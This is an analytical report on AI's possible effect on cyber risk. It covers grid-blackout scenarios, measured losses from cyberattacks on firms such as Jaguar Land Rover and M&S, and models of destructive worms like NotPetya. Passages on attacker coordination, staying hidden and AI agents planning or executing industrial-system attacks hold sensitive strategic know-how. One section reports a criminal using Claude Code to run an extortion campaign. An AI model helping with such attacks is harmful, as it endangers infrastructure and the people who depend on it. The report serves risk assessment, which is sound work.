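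Experts still disagree about which threats to the grid matter most. In *Securing the Grid*, Bauer, Pileggi and Sekar blame this on the very different ways researchers model the threats. Lloyd's, for example, assumed a successful attack because it wanted to test insurers, while van der Merwe asks what attackers would need to succeed. Tomes's *Electric Grid Cyberattack* (2024) built on the Lloyd's scenario and also described attacks that could do about $100 billion of damage. Van der Merwe advised on it, so it isn't an independent check on his work.

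### Two ways to keep the power off for a week

Van der Merwe studied two kinds of attack: physically damaging critical equipment, and causing a cascading blackout and then preventing the grid from recovering.

Damaged equipment can keep the power off for a long time because replacements are scarce. The United States cannot make its own extra-high-voltage transformers, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing the Modern Grid* (2026). But grids have spare capacity, and protective devices disconnect machinery before it burns out. An attacker would have to defeat those devices at many sites and damage more equipment than operators could work around. Even in the Lloyd's scenario, protective devices make the attack useless in 57 per cent of the control rooms the hackers get into.

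A cascading blackout can start with much less damage. The 2003 blackout began with a few failed power lines in Ohio. Supply and demand on a grid have to match at every moment. When a line or power station fails, others take over its load, and they disconnect too if this overloads them. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes a cascade as an uncontrolled series of failures that several rare events set off together, and warns that AI agents could cause disturbances at many points at once.

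That blackout also shows why a cascade usually ends quickly. Power stations that disconnect to protect themselves are mostly undamaged, so engineers can restart them within days. To keep 100 million people without power for a week, an attacker would have to keep disrupting the recovery while every utility in the country was looking for intruders. Operators might also split the grid into self-sufficient "islands", a defence that Johns Hopkins APL's *Weathering the Storm* (2026) examines. But a cascade can slow its own repair, as in Italy in 2003, when the loss of power disabled communications and made the blackout worse.

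Van der Merwe found no single narrow technical bottleneck for either kind of attack. Past attacks on utilities fit this finding. Hackers have cut power at three companies on the same day, tried to disable protective devices, and stayed hidden inside American utilities for months or years. But nobody has done all of this at dozens of sites at once.

He concluded that the main limit is operational capacity, because an attacker would have to coordinate people with many skills against dozens or even hundreds of targets. Some would have to break into office networks, while others worked out how each utility's equipment behaved. They would also have to keep their access secret until everything was ready. An AI developer therefore can't rule out this scenario by showing that its model is bad at one task, such as writing code for industrial controllers.

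### States that fear retaliation

Powerful states are the attackers most likely to have this capacity. A 2017 paper from the Council on Foreign Relations said that utilities' security measures were unlikely to stop a determined and capable adversary. Van der Merwe thinks that top-tier states may already be able to carry out a $100 billion attack, and that the prospect of retaliation or escalation does much to deter them outside active conflict. If so, AI would make such an attack easier for states that are already choosing not to launch one. He therefore considers AI's effect on the risk unclear.

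Other researchers have built the same restraint into their risk models. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes two scenarios in which attackers at RAND's OC4 level, the second highest, sabotage the American grid. In the smaller one, they cause an outage at a regional utility with about 500,000 customers. In the larger one, they want to be able to cut off a big part of the grid and cause billions of dollars in direct losses without doing enough damage to "trigger unequivocal retaliation". The researchers assumed this restraint, so the scenarios are not evidence that real states would show it.

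The group in the Lloyd's scenario avoids retaliation by staying anonymous, which a real attacker could not count on. An operation against dozens of utilities would leave a lot of evidence, and if a third of the population had lost electricity, the government might retaliate on strong suspicion. Governments can also identify attackers fairly quickly. France took four weeks to blame a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard for an attack on refrigeration equipment in October 2026.

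Van der Merwe's argument about deterrence is weaker for states just below the top level, such as Iran and North Korea, if they cannot yet carry out a $100 billion attack. American intelligence agencies have already blamed Iran for attacks on water systems during its conflict with the United States. If such attacks have stayed small more because of limited ability than fear of retaliation, AI that supplied the ability would raise the risk.

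### Less skilled attackers

People worry about criminals and terrorists partly because these groups may fear retaliation less than states do. Van der Merwe answers that an AI system that could help lower-skilled attackers cause $100 billion of damage by attacking the grid would probably pose more serious risks in other domains. Its developer would therefore already have good reasons to restrict it.

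The Center for AI Safety's *AI is Assisting Cyberattacks* warns that AI able to attack infrastructure from start to finish might be easier to acquire than nuclear weapons and could upset the balance of power. This does not contradict van der Merwe, who is asking which scenario should cause a developer to take precautions. AI could make a catastrophic grid attack more likely even if developers saw signs of some other danger first.

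His answer assumes that the other dangers would arrive no later than the danger to the grid. AI models' hacking skills have improved very quickly since April 2026. If they keep improving faster than other dangerous skills, a model might be able to organise an attack on the grid before it posed a greater danger in any other domain.

### Why $10 billion may be a better threshold

AI developers can decide in advance to take costly precautions, such as limiting who can use a model, once it reaches a certain level of ability. Van der Merwe thinks the $100 billion scenario is a poor choice for that threshold, because a developer that waited for a model to make such an attack possible might act after the model had already become more dangerous in other ways.

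He suggests that $10 billion may be a better threshold because attacks of that size appear qualitatively easier. At $143 per person-day, $10 billion of damage takes 70 million person-days without power, such as ten million people for a week or 70 million for a day. The 2003 blackout came close to this by accident. An attacker might therefore reach $10 billion by starting a cascade, without sustaining the blackout for a week or destroying much equipment.

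The security company Centrii describes one possible attack of roughly this size. According to Batteries International, Centrii calculated that compromising about 1,500 battery units, or 5.4 per cent of those supporting the Texas grid, could destabilise the grid. The resulting blackout could affect 30 million people and cost between $12 billion and $65 billion. At $143 per person-day, that range corresponds to outages of about 3 to 15 days. Centrii is paid to help energy companies assess such risks, so it has a commercial interest in finding large ones.

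A lower threshold would also make AI developers take precautions sooner and more often, which is a drawback if the attack never comes. Van der Merwe still finds the $100 billion scenario useful for thinking about the wider range of risks to infrastructure.

### Whether AI agents could do the coordinating

If operational capacity is the main limit, whether a $100 billion blackout is possible depends largely on whether AI can supply that capacity. AI agents can already do several kinds of skilled work, and an attacker can run many copies at once. Sulmeyer similarly argues that AI will make cyberattacks more strategic mainly by easing the shortage of experts.

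*AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a November report to Congress from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes AI agents that carry out several stages of an attack with minimal human input as an emerging trend. In one of its examples, from February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack and got into several devices with stolen passwords. Such attacks are far easier than disabling a power station, but they show AI doing work that used to need more people.

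In October the security company Frenos published tests of ten AI models' ability to plan attacks on industrial systems. The models received information about possible targets and had to work out the steps needed to reach a given objective. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, reports these results from 2,520 attempts to produce a complete plan:

| Models | Share of attempts that succeeded |
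|---|---|
| Best three of the ten | About 90 per cent |
| Three models that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9 to 31.9 per cent |
| Strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2 per cent |
| Strongest American open-weight model | 5.2 per cent |

Frenos used a fairly simple setup, and its co-founder Harry Thomas said better tools might have improved the scores. But the company did not name the models, so outsiders can't tell whether the weaker ones lacked the skill or refused to help. Frenos also sells security to industrial companies, which gives it a reason to publicise alarming results. Above all, the models only had to write plans, and a plan can look correct but still fail because a valve doesn't behave as its manual describes or an engineer notices something odd.

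The consulting firm Booz Allen tested whether AI agents could carry out attacks, not only plan them. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios in the firm's isolated laboratory. They found their way through unfamiliar industrial systems, adapted when something blocked them, and moved physical equipment. In one case they got from the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. Booz Allen has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells security services, but its results are stronger evidence than written plans. However, the laboratory is much smaller than a regional grid, and the agents did not have to attack dozens of utilities at once.

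The variety of equipment across a grid could slow AI agents down. Kovacs (2026), in *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars*, reports that researchers at the security company Forescout used Claude to adapt an exploit for one industrial controller to another model from the same manufacturer. The work took hours and cost hundreds of dollars, and the attempt ended by permanently disabling the device. At $500 each, adapting an exploit to 100 kinds of controller would cost $50,000, which a state could afford, and agents could do the work in parallel. But if some attempts ruin the device, the attacker would need spare equipment to practise on.

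Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) treats attackers' lack of knowledge about industrial processes as their main obstacle, whereas van der Merwe found no single technical bottleneck. The security company Kaspersky thinks this knowledge is building up in public AI models because industrial firms ask them for help with their own equipment. It expects attackers to use that knowledge eventually.

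### Many targets at once

Hackers can already damage equipment at hundreds of places almost simultaneously. On 11 and 12 October 2026, in an attack that France blamed on Iran, they changed the defrost settings on refrigeration controllers in more than 700 French shops. This caused fires and ruined food, with losses in the tens of millions of euros, according to IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026). The group CyberAv3ngers, which probably belongs to the same Iranian unit, now runs AI tools on its own servers. But researchers at the security company Recorded Future have not linked those servers to the French attack, and there is no public evidence that AI helped carry it out.

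The attackers could reach so many shops because the shops had similar controllers exposed to the internet. Power companies are harder to attack together when their equipment differs, because an attacker has to do more separate work at each one. But they buy from many of the same suppliers. Chinese manufacturers produce 70 to 90 per cent of essential grid components such as inverters, batteries and control systems, according to Idaho National Laboratory.

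Small improvements in reliability could also matter a great deal in an attack on many sites. An attacker with access to 100 sites might need to disable at least 50 of them on the same day. If each attempt has a 40 per cent chance of working, independently of the others, the whole attack has about a 3 per cent chance of succeeding. If AI raises the chance at each site to 60 per cent, the whole attack has about a 98 per cent chance. In practice the attempts would not be independent, because the same mistake could ruin many of them, so an attacker using AI agents would have a strong reason to test the agents thoroughly first.

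Speed would help an attacker keep the operation secret. Suppose that each of the 100 footholds has a 1 per cent chance of being discovered each month, and that one discovery leads every utility to search its network and remove the intruders. If preparation takes six months, the attacker has a 0.2 per cent chance of staying hidden at every site (0.99⁶⁰⁰). If AI cuts the preparation to a week, the chance rises to about 78 per cent. Real defenders may be less thorough. In the Lloyd's scenario, a few companies notice suspicious traffic but don't tell the others.

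AI could therefore weaken the limit that van der Merwe thinks matters most, and the tests published since his report make this more plausible than it was in July. In those tests, agents have not yet attacked many defended utilities at once or kept a grid down while engineers tried to restore it. If agents learn to do both, deterrence might still prevent a $100 billion attack in peacetime, but a war with a major power could remove that protection at short notice.

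## What cyberattacks have cost ordinary firms

Attacks on ordinary firms happen every day, so researchers have far more evidence about their cost than about the cost of a week-long blackout, but nobody knows the total. Losses counted by a published method come to billions of dollars a year. The news often reports totals in the trillions, but there is little evidence for them. Very little of the counted loss has been linked to AI, though most of the data stop at the end of 2025, before Anthropic announced Mythos.

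### What counts as a loss

A ransom is often a small part of what an attack costs, and some expensive attacks involve no ransom. CSIS puts the short-term costs of the Equifax breach at $221.5 million and the legal settlements at $575 million to $700 million. Equifax also had to spend at least $1 billion on court-ordered security improvements. That spending more than doubles the total, but whether it counts as a loss is debatable, because Equifax got better security for its money and probably needed it anyway.

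Halstead and Righetti distinguish direct costs, which fall on the firms that attackers hit, from indirect costs, which fall on those firms' suppliers and customers. Both can include lost sales, and the indirect costs can be larger. Halstead and Righetti found only one study of NotPetya's cost with a published method. In it, Crosignani and colleagues compared 233 customers and 320 suppliers of eight large victims with similar firms that had no such connection to the victims. The customers' profits fell by about four times as much as the victims reported losing, while the suppliers showed no significant effect.

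Adding up firms' losses can exaggerate the loss to the economy. If a factory can't deliver, some customers may buy from a rival, whose gain partly offsets the factory's loss. Others wait, and the factory records the sale in the next quarter. In the NotPetya study, some unaffected firms may have picked up business from affected ones, in which case the gap between the two groups would overstate the harm. Repair costs are not offset by rivals' sales or recovered through later ones.

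### Why the trillion-dollar totals are unreliable

The best-known total comes from the research firm Cybersecurity Ventures, which predicted that cybercrime would cost the world $10.5 trillion in 2025, about 9 per cent of world output. The firm started from an estimate of $6 trillion for 2021 and assumed growth of 15 per cent a year, so the 2025 figure does not reflect actual losses after 2021.

Older estimates have similar problems. Halstead and Righetti examined a list of damage figures for major attacks since 1998 and found almost no information about how anyone had calculated them. At a congressional hearing in 2003, estimates for a single worm, SoBig, ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. The Melissa worm did more than $1 billion of damage according to one source, but just over $80 million according to its creator's plea agreement.

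Many of the largest early cost estimates came from Mi2g, a security company that used a secret model and stood to gain from the publicity. Its data imply that damage from major attacks grew 46-fold between 1999 and 2003. A survey of American organisations by the Computer Security Institute and the FBI found only a 1.6-fold increase over the same period. From the same 1999 figure, damage would have reached $120 billion in 2003 at Mi2g's growth rate, but $4 billion at the survey's. Halstead and Righetti would not be surprised if the estimates from before 2005 were at least ten times too high.

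Tom Johansmeyer, who compiled the list, knew that the figures were poor. Where sources disagreed, he used the highest figure, because he wanted to show that even then cyber risk was smaller than people feared. This was reasonable for his purpose, but anyone who reuses the list to show how dangerous cyberattacks are will exaggerate the danger.

A total can also depend heavily on an assumption about how many victims don't report their losses. The Consumer Federation of America estimated that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online scams and crimes in 2025 (beSpacific, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes*, 2026). That is about seven times what victims reported to the FBI. Most victims probably don't report their losses, but if actual losses were three times the reported amount, the total would be about $63 billion.

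### What victims report

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records $20.877 billion of losses, up from $16.6 billion in 2024, from about a million complaints. Less than half of this came from criminals hacking into firms. Investment fraud, which mainly affects individuals, accounted for $8.6 billion. The largest category that mainly affects firms was business email compromise, which cost victims $3.05 billion. In this type of fraud, a criminal poses as a boss or supplier and persuades someone to send a payment.

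The FBI groups ransomware, data breaches, malware, botnets and phone-number hijacking as "cyber threats". Together they account for about $518 million, or 2.5 per cent of the total. The ransomware figure, $32 million from 3,611 complaints, is much too low because it normally leaves out lost business, wages, equipment and the cost of outside help, and because some victims report no amount.

These numbers allow only a very rough guess at the worldwide cost to firms. Reported U.S. losses from email compromise and cyber threats total about $3.6 billion. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the same rate elsewhere would give about $14 billion worldwide. Multiplying by seven for unreported losses, as the Consumer Federation does for consumers, gives about $100 billion. The invented figure of $50 billion a year used earlier for attacks on ordinary firms falls between these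 two estimates, but they are far apart and both leave out most lost business.

### Ransoms and insurance claims

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, publishes the most widely used count of ransom payments. Its 2023 figure of $1.23 billion is a record, according to MEXC's *On-chain Ransomware Payments Declined to $820 Million in 2025*. The figures for later years come from The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*, and the shares of victims who paid come from Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*.

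| Year | Ransom payments traced | Share of victims who paid |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1.23 billion | 72.2 per cent |
| 2024 | $892 million | 63.8 per cent |
| 2025 | $820 million (first count) | 28.8 per cent |

The apparent 8 per cent fall in payments in 2025 may disappear as Chainalysis traces more of them. It first counted $813 million for 2024 and later raised this to $892 million. It expects the 2025 figure to rise to about $900 million, so criminals probably earned about as much in 2025 as in 2024.

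DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026) reports that 24 per cent of the victims the security consultancy S-RM dealt with paid a ransom in 2025, up from 14 per cent in 2024. Verizon's figure, 31 per cent, is close to Chainalysis's. All three companies' figures suggest that most victims now refuse to pay, but the figures differ on whether refusal is becoming more common. The size of a typical ransom is also uncertain. S-RM reports an average of $296,000, while Chainalysis reports a median of $59,565. A few very large payments raise an average much more than a median, and firms that hire a consultancy are probably larger than most victims.

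Insurers have better records of the total cost to a firm, because they see the bills. Allianz reported that the average size of its cyber claims fell by more than half in the first half of 2025, and that claims above €1 million became about 30 per cent less frequent. It attributed this partly to its large clients' investment in security. British insurers, by contrast, paid out £197 million in cyber claims in 2024, more than three times as much as in 2023, according to the Association of British Insurers. Claims data leave out uninsured firms, including many small ones and, reportedly, the victim of Britain's most expensive cyberattack.

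The International Monetary Fund (IMF) found in April 2024 that most of the direct losses firms reported were modest, at around $0.5 million. Rare, extreme losses had more than quadrupled in size since 2017, to $2.5 billion, about 5,000 times a typical loss. The attack on Change Healthcare, shortly before the IMF published, eventually cost its parent company about $3 billion.

### Jaguar Land Rover

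The British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover shut down its systems after hackers got in, and stopped production at its British factories for five weeks from 1 September 2025. The British government guaranteed a loan to the company. In October the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit set up by the insurance industry, estimated the cost to Britain at £1.9 billion and the number of organisations affected at more than 5,000, according to Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*.

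The CMC estimated the cost using a model with six measures, including lost business at JLR and its suppliers, incident response, and rebuilding the computer systems, as Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss* explains. The model gave a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. The CMC warned that the cost could be higher if the attack had seriously affected operational technology or if production took unexpectedly long to recover, according to teiss' *Cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover costs company £1.9 billion, says CMC*.

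JLR would bear more than half the cost, according to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed*. That leaves less than £950 million for the other 5,000 organisations, or under £190,000 each on average. Losses varied widely, because a small firm that made parts only for JLR had almost no income for weeks. Some suppliers also had to wait for money they had already earned. More than three weeks into the shutdown, JLR said in its *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025) that it was still working through a backlog of payments to them.

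JLR recorded £196 million of direct costs from the attack, according to OffSeq's *Jaguar Land Rover confirms major disruption and £196M cost from September cyberattack*, but this excludes the profit on cars it never built. JLR (2026) reported a loss of £444 million before tax and exceptional items for the nine months to December 2025, compared with a profit of £1.6 billion a year earlier. The attack explains only part of that £2 billion fall, which JLR also blamed on American tariffs, a weaker Chinese market and the planned end of old Jaguar models. If the CMC is right that JLR's share of the cost was at least £950 million, the attack caused about half the fall or more.

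National statistics allow a partial check of the CMC's estimate. The Office for National Statistics found that British vehicle production fell by 28.6 per cent in September 2025, which took about 0.17 percentage points, or roughly £0.4 billion, off that month's gross domestic product (GDP). Production stayed low through October and returned to normal only in mid-November, so a total above £1 billion is plausible. However, The Independent had reported that nobody expected a full recovery until January 2026. If the CMC's model assumed a similarly slow recovery, its estimate may be somewhat too high.

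JLR later recovered some of the lost sales. JLR (2026) reported in May that its revenue in the first three months of 2026 was 51.4 per cent higher than in the previous quarter, though still lower than a year earlier. Even the full £1.9 billion would be only about 0.06 per cent of Britain's annual output. The attack was a disaster for some suppliers but did little lasting damage to the economy, which fits Halstead's argument that past cyberattacks have been small relative to the economy as a whole.

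### Marks and Spencer

In April 2025 hackers attacked two British retailers, Marks and Spencer (M&S) and the Co-op. M&S stopped taking online orders for about six weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre treated the two attacks as one event and put the total cost at £270 million to £440 million, according to Computer Weekly's *M&S, Co-op attacks a ‘Category 2 cyber hurricane’, say UK experts*.

The CMC used data on shoppers' spending for this estimate. *M&S and Co-op Hacks Classified as Single Cyber Event*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that average daily spending fell by 22 per cent at M&S while its online shop was closed, and by 11 per cent at the Co-op in the first 30 days. The CMC then added the losses of franchisees and suppliers, and the cost of repairs, lawyers and notifying customers. Judging by the companies' own figures, the upper half of the range is more likely. M&S expected to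 lose about £300 million of operating profit before insurance and savings elsewhere, and the Co-op later expected to lose about £120 million of profit over the year.

Britain probably lost less than M&S and the Co-op did, because most of their customers could buy similar goods from other British shops. JLR's lost sales are less likely to have stayed in the country, because it exports most of its cars and many of its competitors build theirs abroad. M&S also received £100 million from its insurers, so adding its full loss to the insurers' payouts would count that money twice.

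M&S told Parliament that the attackers got in by an impersonation that involved a third party. There is no public evidence that the attackers used AI against M&S, the Co-op or JLR.

### Whether AI shows up in the losses

Anthropic disclosed the clearest early case of AI-assisted extortion in August 2025. A criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. Claude helped find targets and break into their networks, chose which data to steal, read the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and drafted the ransom notes. Three months earlier, Carlini and colleagues had predicted that criminals would use AI to read stolen files and tailor their demands.

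Some demands exceeded $500,000, but Anthropic did not say whether anyone paid. If all 17 victims had paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, about 1 per cent of the ransoms that Chainalysis traced in 2025. The victims included health-care providers, emergency services and government bodies, so the case is some evidence against the idea that criminals who use AI will mostly hurt ordinary firms.

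For 2025 the FBI published its first figures on crimes in which victims mentioned AI. Such complaints accounted for $893 million, or 4 per cent of all reported losses, and 71 per cent of that was investment fraud. For the four types of crime below, which matter most to firms, the combined share was only about 1 per cent:

| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI |
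|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30.3 million |
| Data breach | $435 million | $4.3 million |
| Malware | $19 million | $1.2 million |
| Ransomware | $32 million | $0 |

Only 16 of the 3,611 ransomware complaints mentioned AI. Victims can recognise a cloned voice on the phone, but they usually can't tell whether AI wrote an email or the malicious code on a server. AI was therefore probably used in more attacks than the complaints show, though nobody knows how many more.

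Changes in total losses can reflect AI's effect even when victims do not recognise that AI was used. Language models are good at writing convincing business emails, so they should help with email compromise more than with most crimes. Email compromise losses reported to the FBI were $2.9 billion in 2023, $2.8 billion in 2024 and $3.05 billion in 2025. The 2025 rise was about 10 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for all reported losses. These figures show no surge since chatbots became widely available, though better checks by banks and employers may have offset some of AI's effect.

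The average price criminals pay for access to a victim's network fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, according to figures from Darkweb IQ, a company that monitors criminal markets, reported by The Record. Chainalysis thinks AI has contributed to the fall by industrialising the work of gaining access, but it also points to the huge supply of passwords that malware has stolen from people's computers. Under the earlier model of when an attack pays, cheaper access makes more firms worth attacking, whatever the cause.

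Attackers also exploit newly published flaws far sooner than they did in 2018, according to CSIS's figures. AI can't explain the whole change, because the comparison starts more than four years before ChatGPT was released. Faster exploitation also doesn't always lead to larger losses. A break-in on the second day after a flaw is published costs a firm more than one on the fiftieth only if the firm would have patched the flaw in between.

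### More attacks and more damage

The yearly loss from attacks is

number of attempts × share that succeed × average loss from each success.

AI can greatly increase the number of attempted attacks while having little effect on their total cost. Some of the extra attempts will fail, and many of the rest may hit firms with little to lose. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the NCSC's finding in March 2026 that attacks by AI models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. If this is still true, a firm that monitors its network will stop many of the extra attempts.

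Ransomware gangs claimed 50 per cent more attacks in 2025 than in 2024, but total payments hardly changed. In 2024, about 64 of every 100 victims paid. On Chainalysis's figures, there were 150 victims in 2025 for every 100 the year before, and about 43 of those 150 paid. The number who paid therefore fell by a third, but the median payment was more than four times as large.

Total losses could have risen sharply that year even though ransom payments did not. The number of victims who refused to pay almost tripled, and each of them still had to repair its systems and may have lost weeks of sales. But that number depends on the gangs' own claims, and gangs sometimes exaggerate or list an old victim again.

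The evidence for 2026 is mostly about attacks, not losses. In November the NCSC reported a marked rise in attacks that used AI, but did not estimate their cost. The lack of a measured rise in damage could mean that defences are working, or that victims have not yet added up their losses. JLR, for example, did not publish its full-year results until eight months after its factories stopped. The FBI usually publishes each year's figures the following spring, so its first yearly total to include the months since Mythos should appear in 2027.

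## Whether AI could bring back destructive computer worms

While the attacks on Jaguar Land Rover and Marks and Spencer each began with a single company, a worm can damage computers at many unrelated companies within hours, as two worms did in 2017. Halstead and Righetti have published the most detailed model of how AI could bring such attacks back. They study only worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on large numbers of machines. They also count only economic losses, so their estimates leave out deaths, espionage and damaged machinery.

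### WannaCry and NotPetya

Both worms relied on hacking tools that the NSA had built for spying. A group called the Shadow Brokers stole the tools and published them on 14 April 2017. The most important was EternalBlue, which let an attacker take complete control of a Windows computer over a network without its user doing anything. After a warning from the NSA, Microsoft had released a patch a month before the leak, but many organisations had not installed it.

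North Korean hackers wrote WannaCry as ransomware. The worm appeared on 12 May and infected some 230,000 computers in about seven hours, including many in England's National Health Service. Then Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, found a "kill switch" that made the worm stop encrypting files if a particular web address existed. He registered the address for a small fee, which stopped most of the damage.

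NotPetya followed on 27 June. Russian hackers spread it through accounting software that about 80 per cent of Ukrainian firms used. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims could not get their data back even if they paid. It infected about 670,000 computers, three-quarters of them in Ukraine, and reached other countries through the internal networks of companies with Ukrainian offices. The shipping company Maersk came close to losing all its data. One of its backup servers, in Ghana, survived only because a power cut had taken it offline.

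The estimate that NotPetya cost about $10 billion comes mainly from Crosignani and colleagues' study. The eight large victims they studied reported losses of $1.8 billion, and their customers lost an estimated $7.3 billion in profit. The total is $9.1 billion in 2017 dollars, or about $12.4 billion today. The study left out governments and all Ukrainian companies. Halstead and Righetti also used a cruder method, based on the Ukrainian finance minister's claim that the attack cost 0.5 per cent of the country's output. It gave $2.6 billion, and they trust it less.

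One estimate puts the cost of WannaCry at $1 billion to $4 billion. The higher figure assumes that each infection cost as much as a NotPetya infection, about $17,000. The lower figure scales up the losses of English hospitals, and the people who made the estimate have little confidence in it.

### How a worse version could reach $100 billion

Three things limited the damage in 2017. WannaCry had a kill switch, NotPetya's authors had tried to confine it to Ukraine, and a patch was already available for the flaws that both worms used. Halstead and Righetti estimated in four ways what the worms might have cost without such limits:

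| Method | Estimated damage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry keeps doubling every 1.2 hours for another 2 to 13 hours | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion | Ignores defenders' response |
| NotPetya costs the whole world 0.5 per cent of output | $408 billion | Relies on the Ukrainian minister's claim, which nobody can check |
| NotPetya destroys 5 per cent of the world's computers | $25 billion | Counts only the cost of new computers |
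| Three scenarios that Lloyd's published in 2019 | $85 billion to $193 billion | Assume that the worm arrives by email |

The third figure seems to contain an arithmetic mistake. Five per cent of two billion computers is 100 million, and replacing them at the report's price of $500 each would cost $50 billion.

The paper suggests that the highest figures are too high. A worm slows down once it has infected a third to a half of the vulnerable machines, because it finds fewer new ones, which gives defenders time to disconnect the rest. Damage also grows more slowly than the number of infections. A company may have to stop work when a tenth of its computers fail, so losing the other nine-tenths adds less. The paper concludes that the worst versions could have cost about $100 billion in 2017.

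Reaching that figure would be harder now. Microsoft said it knew of no WannaCry infections among Windows 10 users, and newer security software looks for suspicious behaviour as well as known malicious code. The paper's range for a worm released today is $10 billion to $150 billion. The top of that range is more than the $100 billion blackout in GovAI's grid report.

### Why elite exploits may be the bottleneck

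Under GovAI's definition, an elite exploit must work against more than 10 million systems. Halstead and Righetti argue that writing one is much harder than all the other work of making a destructive worm. If they are right, AI could remove the main obstacle by getting good at this one narrow kind of task.

Their best evidence is the history of worms. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers often launched worms that infected huge numbers of computers. Better email filters and faster patching then made this much harder. In a list of major worm attacks up to 2023, the only ones after 2009 are WannaCry and NotPetya, which both appeared within eleven weeks of the 2017 leak of NSA hacking tools.

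Prices also suggest that lone hackers cannot write elite exploits. NSA analysts reportedly spent nearly a year on EternalBlue, which by one estimate cost between $100,000 and $1 million to develop. Brokers now pay $1 million to $7 million for an elite exploit, while the part of a worm that encrypts or wipes files costs about $1,000. If lone hackers could write elite exploits, so many would be for sale that the price would collapse.

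Attacks on physical equipment have a different cost structure. Estimates for the code behind Stuxnet range from $3 million to $20 million. The whole operation against Iran's nuclear programme cost $1 billion to $2 billion, because it also needed human spies and replica centrifuges for testing. The code was therefore at most 2 per cent of the cost, and an AI model that wrote it for free would have barely reduced the total. GovAI's grid report likewise found no single technical bottleneck for attacks on power systems.

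However, the events of 2017 also count against the bottleneck claim. After the leak, anyone could download EternalBlue, and some of the many lone hackers would surely have liked to use it in a destructive worm. But states launched both major attacks, and even North Korea's hackers made serious mistakes in WannaCry's code. The other steps must therefore take considerable skill, at least for someone working quickly. Lone hackers had only about three months before patches would have made the leaked tools much less useful.

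Russia may also have had elite exploits of its own and saved them for spying. If so, the leak gave it a tool it could risk losing, and its use of that tool is weaker evidence that it lacked the skill to build one.

### Who would release a worm

Making worms easier to build would increase the danger only if some of the people who could then build one also wanted to release it. Halstead and Righetti asked how likely it was, over a year, that at least one attacker at each level of RAND's scale would release a data-damaging worm if able to. The answers disagree most about well-organised groups and states:

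| Attackers | Authors | Median expert | Median forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists (OC1) | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Individual professionals (OC2) | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Criminal groups and similar (OC3) | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| States such as North Korea (OC4) | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| Leading states (OC5) | 3% | 35% | 5% |

The figures are high for individuals because there are so many of them. Among perhaps a million hobbyists, somebody will probably want to cause chaos or show off. From 1998 to 2005, individuals launched between four and nine worms to cause damage, despite the risk of prison.

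For criminal groups, the paper's low figure seems more convincing than the survey's. A worm that nobody can control is a poor way to collect ransoms. WannaCry's payment addresses received only about $250,000, partly because of errors in its design. North Korea has stolen much more through targeted attacks, taking $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank and up to $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange.

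Worms also attract attention that criminals would rather avoid. In 2008 a Ukrainian gang released Conficker, which infected about 10 million computers, but they never used it for a major attack because so many investigators were watching. A worm can also spread into the country that shelters its creators. Russia rarely prosecutes hackers, but it made arrests after the Colonial Pipeline attack caused a diplomatic dispute with the United States.

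AI could make part of this easier by negotiating with thousands of victims at once, but it would not reduce the police attention. The OC3 level also includes some terrorist organisations, which might not care about arrest, though no terrorist group is known to have launched a major worm of this kind. The authors say they have low confidence in their figures for OC3 and above.

### Working through the model

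The model treats each level of attackers as a unit. The chance that a level produces an attack in a given year is

chance that it can build a worm × chance that at least one member is willing.

Building a worm means both writing an elite exploit and doing everything else. The table uses the authors' middle estimates for a world without further improvements in AI. The last column multiplies the other three:

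| Level | Can write an elite exploit | Can do the rest | At least one is willing | Chance of an attack per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| OC2 | 0.1% | 8% | 85% | 0.007% |
| OC3 | 6% | 33% | 4% | 0.08% |
| OC4 | 33% | 100% | 4% | 1.3% |
| OC5 | 95% | 100% | 3% | 2.9% |

The chance of at least one attack is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)(1 − *p*₅), where each *p* is a figure from the last column. This is about 4.2 per cent a year. If the first worm did $10 billion of damage, the expected annual loss would be about $0.4 billion, rising to $6.3 billion if it did $150 billion of damage.

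Two such attacks since 2009 imply a higher rate, about 13 per cent a year. But both worms used stolen exploits, while the table covers attackers who write their own.

The paper then supposes that AI improves enough to meet a condition it calls Elite Exploit Uplift, in which 25 per cent of OC2 hackers with access to the best AI models could find the necessary flaws and write elite exploits in three months of full-time work. Its default assumption is that these models are open-weight and have no safeguards.

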